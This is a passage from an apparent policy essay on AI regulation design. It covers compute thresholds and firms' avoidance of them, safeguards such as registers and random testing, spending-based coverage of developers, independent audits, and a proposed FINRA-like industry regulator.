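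This is modest evidence against raising the threshold, since the bank might have failed under the old rules too. But it shows that a regulator that can adjust a threshold may use that power to loosen the rules, and that the consequences can take years to appear. Anyone reviewing an AI threshold should therefore look at what has happened to the companies and models that the previous change released from oversight.

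### How companies respond to a sharp line

Companies may also limit their size to avoid a rule. Many French labor regulations begin at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that French firms cluster just below that number. They estimated that the regulations cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. Their main estimate of the loss to the whole economy was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend on an economic model, so they are less certain than the clustering, which can be seen by counting firms of each size.

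Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn in *Beyond FLOPs* that AI developers might similarly train their models only up to a compute threshold. Those models could be more error-prone than if they had been trained further, in which case a safety law would have made them worse. This is a prediction, and a developer with a promising model would probably not stop training it just to avoid publishing a few documents. It would have more reason to stop if crossing the threshold triggered expensive audits, or if it could get the same improvement from better methods.

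A developer might also leave some of its computing out of the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could game a threshold if the rules let them omit repeated computations and discarded versions of a model. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on the version it releases and 0.4 × 10²⁶ on versions it abandons. Its total exceeds California's threshold only if the abandoned versions count. But counting everything would subject a careful developer that runs many experiments to the law sooner than one that gets lucky on its first attempt.

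Regulators can discourage firms from staying just below a threshold by adding duties in steps. A developer that had to file a short report at one level, run tests at the next and get an outside audit only at the top would have less to gain by stopping just short of any level.

### Five safeguards

The American supplement record and these other cases suggest five safeguards for a lighter tier. Existing AI laws have only some of them.

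| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | AI laws so far |
|---|---|---|
| A register of products in the lighter tier | Misclassification, and exemptions that spread unnoticed | No register of models below the compute thresholds |
| Random checks | Misclassification | No requirement to test models at random |
| A power to move a single product into the stricter tier | Avoidance and misclassification | The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations |
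| Scheduled review of the threshold | Drift | California's technology department must recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them |
| Judges whom the company does not choose | Self-serving certification | The Commission decides when a developer contests its status, but Illinois lets developers choose their auditors |

An AI register would need a minimum size, because developers release so many small models and variants that listing them all would mostly add clutter. It might cover only models trained with at least 10²⁴ operations. An entry could give the developer's name, an estimate of the training compute and whether anyone can download the model. Even a small company could provide this quickly. Dishonest developers might not register, but a customer or cloud company could at least notice that a model was missing.

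Random checks should work better for AI than for supplements, because there are far fewer models near the threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply that roughly 50 models will fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026. If five of them had dangerous abilities and a regulator tested 15 at random, the sample would have about an 85 percent chance of including at least one dangerous model. Testing 15 supplements out of 100,000 would reveal almost nothing. The regulator should pay for these tests, since the developers would have done nothing to prompt them.

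The power to move a single product to a stricter tier works best if officials also have milder options. The TGA can attach extra conditions to an individual medicine, and did so twice in 2024–25. It also requires companies to get clearance for each batch of certain products that may contain toxic aristolochic acids, but doesn't require this for all herbal products. For AI, a regulator might require one extra test or better protection against theft before imposing the full set of duties. It would also need to publish its criteria and offer an appeal process, or developers could reasonably complain that officials were setting the threshold wherever they liked.

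### Should the threshold rise with the largest models?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning examine an alternative that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is about 15 such models each year, so the regulator's workload would stay fairly steady.

Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is then a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁵, and a startup's model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is above it. If a bigger company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶ and the startup's model falls below it.

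That would spare the startup the extra duties, but its model would be just as capable as before. The startup would also have trouble planning, because the threshold would depend on training runs that competitors usually keep secret. One company's unusually large run could raise the threshold enough to release many of its competitors from oversight. By Kumar and Manning's count, OpenAI's GPT-3 accounted for 46 percent of the compute used to train notable models in 2020.

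A moving threshold would still miss capable models that took little compute to train. A developer whose methods were 12 times as efficient could match the largest model's capabilities and stay below the threshold.

### Combining compute with capability tests

Another approach is to use compute only to choose which models to test, as Heim and Koessler proposed, and to base each model's safeguards on the results. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* makes a similar recommendation, that Congress have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develop a definition of frontier models based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

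Basing a developer's duties on its model's test results would reduce misclassification. The developer of a large customer service model might have to test it, but would have no further duties if the model did badly at biology and hacking. A smaller research model that did well at them would need stronger safeguards.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see a serious problem with capability thresholds. If developers face stricter rules once they discover a dangerous ability, they have a reason not to look for one. The public depends heavily on developers' own research into what their models can do, so discouraging it could leave everyone knowing less. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a model's abilities are hardest to measure during training, when some of the dangers may first appear.

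A legislature could reduce developers' incentive not to look for risks by requiring every model above a fairly low compute threshold to take the same tests. Published tests with clear passing scores would also partly address Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's concern that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. But someone would have to keep replacing the tests, since METR found that models can outgrow them within months.

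Testing could be expensive for small developers, especially if it involved experiments with human volunteers. A regulator could start with a cheap automated test and require the experiments only for models that did well on it. Even highly capable models below the compute threshold would still be missed unless the regulator also tested some of them at random.

### Regulating developers instead of models

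Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law cover large developers. Their sample wording applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Regulators could look at everything a covered company did, including how it protected its research from theft, vetted its staff and used its models internally.

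Some dangers come from combining things that look fairly safe on their own. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has been trained on that knowledge. A rule applied to one model at a time could miss what the two might do together.

Regulating the developer also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models almost weekly. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and whenever it made a particularly risky decision.

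This approach places no burden on small developers, because they stay below the spending threshold. A large company could try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. But courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and the split would be easy to spot because there are only a few companies at the frontier. A spending threshold also covers a rich startup with few customers, which California's revenue test treats as small.

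A small company may have a dangerous model. Ball expects any ability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. At that rate, something that costs $1 billion to develop now would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. A spending threshold would cover the first company to develop it and miss most of those that followed. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" to this problem. They suggest investing in defenses for critical infrastructure, which would help no matter who attacked.

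Their proposal is therefore strongest if the main danger comes from the newest and least understood systems. If older abilities stay dangerous, regulators would also need some information about smaller companies. A register and random tests could provide it without putting every startup under the same rules as a company that spends $1 billion.

### Audits by people the company did not choose

All of these designs need someone to check the developer's account. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate to require independent audits. The coalition also wanted the government, not AI companies, to set the safety standards.

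Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the most detailed proposal. They want auditors to examine the whole company, using private information, and they describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. At the second, auditors see more for themselves and cover more of the company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues say the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet, so even a good audit today would depend partly on the company's honesty.

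Brundage and colleagues propose several rules for AI auditing that would address the kind of conflicts of interest seen in private GRAS decisions. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want other ways to pay auditors, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and have a regulator assign the auditor.

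A separate body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American companies' accounts, would oversee the auditors and could take away their accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for groups that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so more auditing could mean more work for their employers. That is another reason to have someone check the auditors, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

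Audits would be hardest on smaller companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend at least the first level for frontier AI, by which they generally mean systems no more than a year behind the most advanced. If an audit cost $2 million, that would be 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 10 percent for one that takes in $20 million. A legislature could limit full audits to large developers, or subsidize them for small ones.

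The standard auditors hold a company to also matters. In Illinois it will be the developer's own framework, which may be weak. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare companies with regulations and the industry's best practices. That is better, but a company could match its competitors and still be unsafe if the whole industry has poor practices.

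There may also be too few qualified auditors. The same ten people kept appearing on the panels that judged food ingredients, and AI audits could rely on a similarly small group. If the law required audits before there were enough people to do them well, companies might get certificates with little scrutiny.

### An industry regulator modeled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body to vet AI models. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI lab, support the idea.

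*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a body, modeled on FINRA, that every frontier developer would have to join. Its technical staff would draft rules and design tests, and separate enforcement staff would examine the companies. A federal supervisor would approve the rules and could write its own if the body failed to act. The main advantages are speed and expertise. Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, which Congress is unlikely to let an ordinary agency pay.

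Thomas would start with a membership threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the federal supervisor would eventually replace with a capability test. The supervisor would control the threshold because member companies would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. The supervisor could also bring in individual companies that had clearly arranged their affairs to avoid membership. These provisions address outdated thresholds and deliberate avoidance, which many proposals for industry self-regulation do not.

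Thomas wants most board members to come from outside the industry, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from industry. The money would come from a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold funding. But those companies would pass the charge on to their customers, including small developers that had no vote on the rules.

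Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute about the lessons of financial crises, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they can't replace public oversight. Steele worries more broadly that AI regulation could end up protecting a few established companies at the public's expense. Outside board members would help, but they would still depend on staff with industry expertise, many of whom would come from the companies being regulated.

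In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) objects to giving one private body so much power. If a developer needed the body's approval to release a model, a refusal could cost the company billions of dollars. The Constitution limits how much of this power Congress can give to private groups, and a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. More government review would make the body more accountable but slower, and speed was one of the main reasons for creating it. Frazier notes that the SEC gradually took more control over the self-regulation of stockbrokers as problems appeared.

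Frazier would instead create several specialized bodies, each under an existing agency. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the capability thresholds for all of them, and decisions to block a model would need government review. A small company with a single-purpose model could skip standards irrelevant to its product. But a company with a general-purpose model might have to deal with several regulators, and Frazier acknowledges that some developers would seek out the most lenient one.

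Membership rules are harder to apply to models that anyone can download, because the original developer may be abroad or have no reason to cooperate. Thomas suggests a public register of downloadable models that have passed safety tests, with the government paying for the first test. American companies could offer only registered models, and would have to declare that they hadn't weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous. A small company could look up a model before using it, much as an Australian shopper can look up a bottle of vitamins. People could still run an unregistered copy on their own computers.
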